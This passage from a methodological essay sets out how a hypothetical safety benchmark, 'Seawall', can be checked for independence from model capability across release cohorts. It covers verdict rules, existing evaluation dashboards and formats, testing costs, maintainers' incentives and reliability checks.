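After the 2028 result, Seawall's maintainer might want to drop the items on which stronger models do better. Once the maintainer has used the 2028 cohort to choose items, that cohort can no longer be used to test them. The cohort joins the construction panel, the benchmark becomes version 2.0, and the test restarts with models released after the new freeze date. The same rule applies if the maintainer changes the metric after seeing the results, or refits the line used to compute a capability-adjusted score. Version 2.0 has no verdict until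 its first cohort closes, and version 1.0's columns stay in the report.

Under this rule, a maintainer who re-filters the items every six months never gets a verdict. This is a drawback for benchmarks that need frequent updates, but the alternative is to keep reporting in-sample flatness as if it were a test result.

The restart does bring a larger panel. In the invented item pool used earlier, where slopes averaged 0.30, 43% of the apparent improvement from filtering on 60 models fails to carry over to new models. With all 214 of Seawall's models, that share falls to 17%. But most of those models date from before the trend appeared, so an item could look flat across all of them and still favour the strongest recent ones. Filtering on only the 62 newest models would focus on the right generation but raise the share to 42%.

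A maintainer can correct a wrong answer key without restarting the test if they learned of the error from the item's content, for example through a user's complaint. They can rescore the stored answers and publish the old and new results together. This does not apply if they searched for errors only among items that favour strong models, because the choice of items to correct then depends on capability, even if every correction is right.

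### Warnings, narrower claims and retirement

The maintainer should decide in advance what each verdict will lead to. These rules would suit a benchmark like Seawall.

| Result | What the maintainer does |
|---|---|
| Undecided once | Puts a warning on the leaderboard with the date of the last confirmed cohort |
| Undecided twice in a row | Drops the claim of independence until a later cohort confirms it |
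| Refuted, but a narrower claim registered beforehand is confirmed | Publishes only the narrower claim |
| Refuted, with no narrower claim confirmed | Withdraws the claim and shows capability next to every safety score |
| Untestable twice in a row | Retires the items as a way of ranking current models |

With 58 independent models, a benchmark whose true correlation is zero gets an undecided verdict about 13% of the time. A warning therefore doesn't prove there is a problem, and its wording should be limited to something like "last confirmed on models released up to June 2027". Two undecided verdicts in a row would happen by chance less than 2% of the time in cohorts of this size, though more often in smaller ones. A steady rise in the correlation is a poor trigger by itself, because three successive figures will be in ascending or descending order about one time in three even if nothing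 has changed.

Narrower claims might cover only models with reasoning switched off, or only the trend among each developer's own models. The maintainer has to register these claims before seeing the cohort's results. Seawall's correlation with capability within developers was 0.50 in 2028, so the within-developer claim fails too.

Maintainers can withdraw the flatness claim without retiring the benchmark, because Seawall may still measure a real safety property that now improves with capability. A company can keep using it to choose between two equally capable models, but a regulator should stop treating a higher score as safety progress beyond what capability explains.

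### What existing dashboards and formats provide

The Center for AI Safety already collects both capability and safety scores for its AI Dashboard. It runs the models itself and ranks them on five text benchmarks, five vision benchmarks and its Risk Index, an average of six tests on which lower is safer. Capability could easily affect that index. One of the six tests compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on difficult academic questions. If a model's accuracy rises from 20% to 50% while it still claims 80% confidence, its overconfidence falls from 60 points to 30. The newsletter that introduced the dashboard does not mention a correlation between the Risk Index and capability.

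HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through common tests, is another possible source of scores, with 142 models and 51 benchmarks by Desai and colleagues' count. But a maintainer can't safely combine its scores with new runs. Desai and colleagues ran three models themselves and compared their rankings with HELM's. The average correlation was only 0.25 on four benchmarks that require free-form answers in an exact format, probably because HELM's prompts include solved examples and theirs did not. It was 0.74 on ten other benchmarks. Both figures are rough because they come from only three models.

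A shared format would at least make such differences visible. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers. Each record covers one run of one model and can store who ran it, the settings, whether higher scores are better, the uncertainty and every answer. By May 2026 the coalition's repository had more than 200,000 results, including some from leaderboards, papers and HELM. The paper names Epoch AI, a research organisation, among the groups that publish the evaluations they run.

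Many of those records lack the details a flatness test needs. The service or software that ran the model is missing or unknown for 98% of results. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of records state the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. These omissions can matter because scores can depend on how a model was tested. Batzner and colleagues cite two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the testers used different software. HELM's records contained empty answers from the Pythia models on a reasoning test, and so scores of zero, but local reruns produced real answers and low scores above zero. If this happens mainly to weak models, it can create a false capability trend.

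The coalition's other project, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a standing report. It combines these results with descriptions of the benchmarks and facts about the models, including release dates, which would let a maintainer sort models into cohorts. The cards have fields for a preregistration link and for whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded, but both were empty for all 635 benchmarks. A live index of saturation is planned, which would help with the ceiling check.

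Evaluation Cards deliberately give no grades or pass marks, so the maintainer would have to judge whether a benchmark's scores are flat against capability. The maintainer could report that judgment in the summary for non-specialists, which has fixed entries for what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended users. "Scores have risen with capability since January 2028" would fit well as the main caveat.

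*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a documentation template that covers a benchmark's purpose, data, scoring, limitations and unsuitable uses. The template has no field for a version, a freeze date, the construction panel or a capability correlation. A maintainer could put a flatness verdict under limitations, but free text there would be hard to compare across benchmarks or over time.

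No public dashboard or documentation format seems to report capability correlations separately for each release cohort, though most of the raw material exists. Maintainers would mainly need to add a label for whether each model belonged to the construction panel or a later cohort, a frozen capability score, and a field for the verdict.

### Costs

Computing is affordable for benchmarks with short questions and answers. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 data-centre chips to run 53 models on 56 benchmarks, with at most 1,000 items from each. That averages about 21 minutes per model and benchmark. At that rate, running a cohort of 60 models on one safety benchmark and eight capability benchmarks would take about 190 hours, or less than $600 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The figure for open models is higher, because the average includes closed models, which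 run on their developers' hardware.

Closed models that reason at length cost much more to test. Suppose a model answers 8,600 items, writes 2,000 tokens for each and costs $10 per million tokens. Testing it costs $172, and testing a cohort of 60 such models costs about $10,000. If every answer used the 16,000 tokens allowed in Breakwater's plan, the cohort would cost about $83,000. Tests of AI agents can cost even more, and none of these figures includes staff time.

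Maintainers could save most of this money by sharing capability scores, which come from eight of the nine benchmarks in the example. If 20 safety benchmarks used the same capability results, each would need the equivalent of 1.4 benchmark runs per model instead of nine, a saving of 84%. Sharing stored results also avoids reruns. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that reproducing the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Desai and colleagues suggest that a researcher with a new benchmark run it on some of the 53 models in their dataset and take the other scores from there. Someone still has to run the benchmarks on each later cohort of models.

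### Incentives and outside checks

Maintainers have an interest in passing their own test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies, lists HELM's safety benchmark and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks among its indicators of safety performance. A maintainer who admits that a benchmark's scores follow capability risks losing this kind of influence. Registration limits how far maintainers can make favourable choices, and a fixed publication date makes a missing result conspicuous. Having someone outside the project calculate the correlation would be better still. The maintainer could also deposit every cohort's scores in the EvalEval repository, where nobody can silently change a record after it is accepted.

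Outside involvement doesn't guarantee good records. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which a model's developer and an outside party had both reported a result on the same benchmark. The developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, but the outside parties supplied only 17% of them on average.

Withdrawn models are a harder problem, although their stored answers are enough to recompute old correlations or apply a corrected scorer. Wang and colleagues, for instance, provide logs, file hashes and scripts that reproduce their reported analysis without calling any model again. But nobody can run new items on a model that its developer has switched off, and Wang and colleagues warn that even available commercial models can't be held completely fixed. When a benchmark restarts with new items, its older models will therefore be mostly open ones. The maintainer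 should report this, because a difference between the new panel and the next cohort could come from comparing open models with closed ones.

Keeping items private discourages developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking the items' quality. Outsiders can still verify the correlation if the maintainer publishes each model's safety and capability scores. To allow fuller checks, Seawall's maintainer could have randomly divided the 600 items into three sets of 200 before the first test, then used one set per half-year and released it afterwards. Repositories such as OpenEval, which stores items together with models' responses, could hold the released sets. With 200 items instead of 600, the random error in a model's score grows from 1.7 points to 2.9, and the share of variance due to real differences falls from 97% to about 92%, still above the 90% standard suggested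 earlier.

Publishing flatness figures may also favor benchmarks that are flat only because they are noisy. Suppose a safety trait correlates at 0.6 with capability, but only 10% of the variance in benchmark scores reflects real differences between models. The measured correlation would be about √0.1 × 0.6, or 0.19, and a test on 58 models would confirm flatness about half the time.

This is why Seawall's report has a row for score variance. A maintainer can fill it in by randomly splitting the items in half and correlating the two half-scores across models. If that correlation is h, the share of variance in the full score due to real differences between models is about 2h/(1 + h). An h of 0.94 gives 97%. The noisy benchmark would have an h of about 0.05, which gives about 10%, far below the 90% standard.

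A benchmark can pass this check and still measure something irrelevant, such as how long a model's answers are. The report should therefore also include the benchmark's correlation, adjusted for capability, with another test of the same safety property. For example, Wang and colleagues found such a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance.
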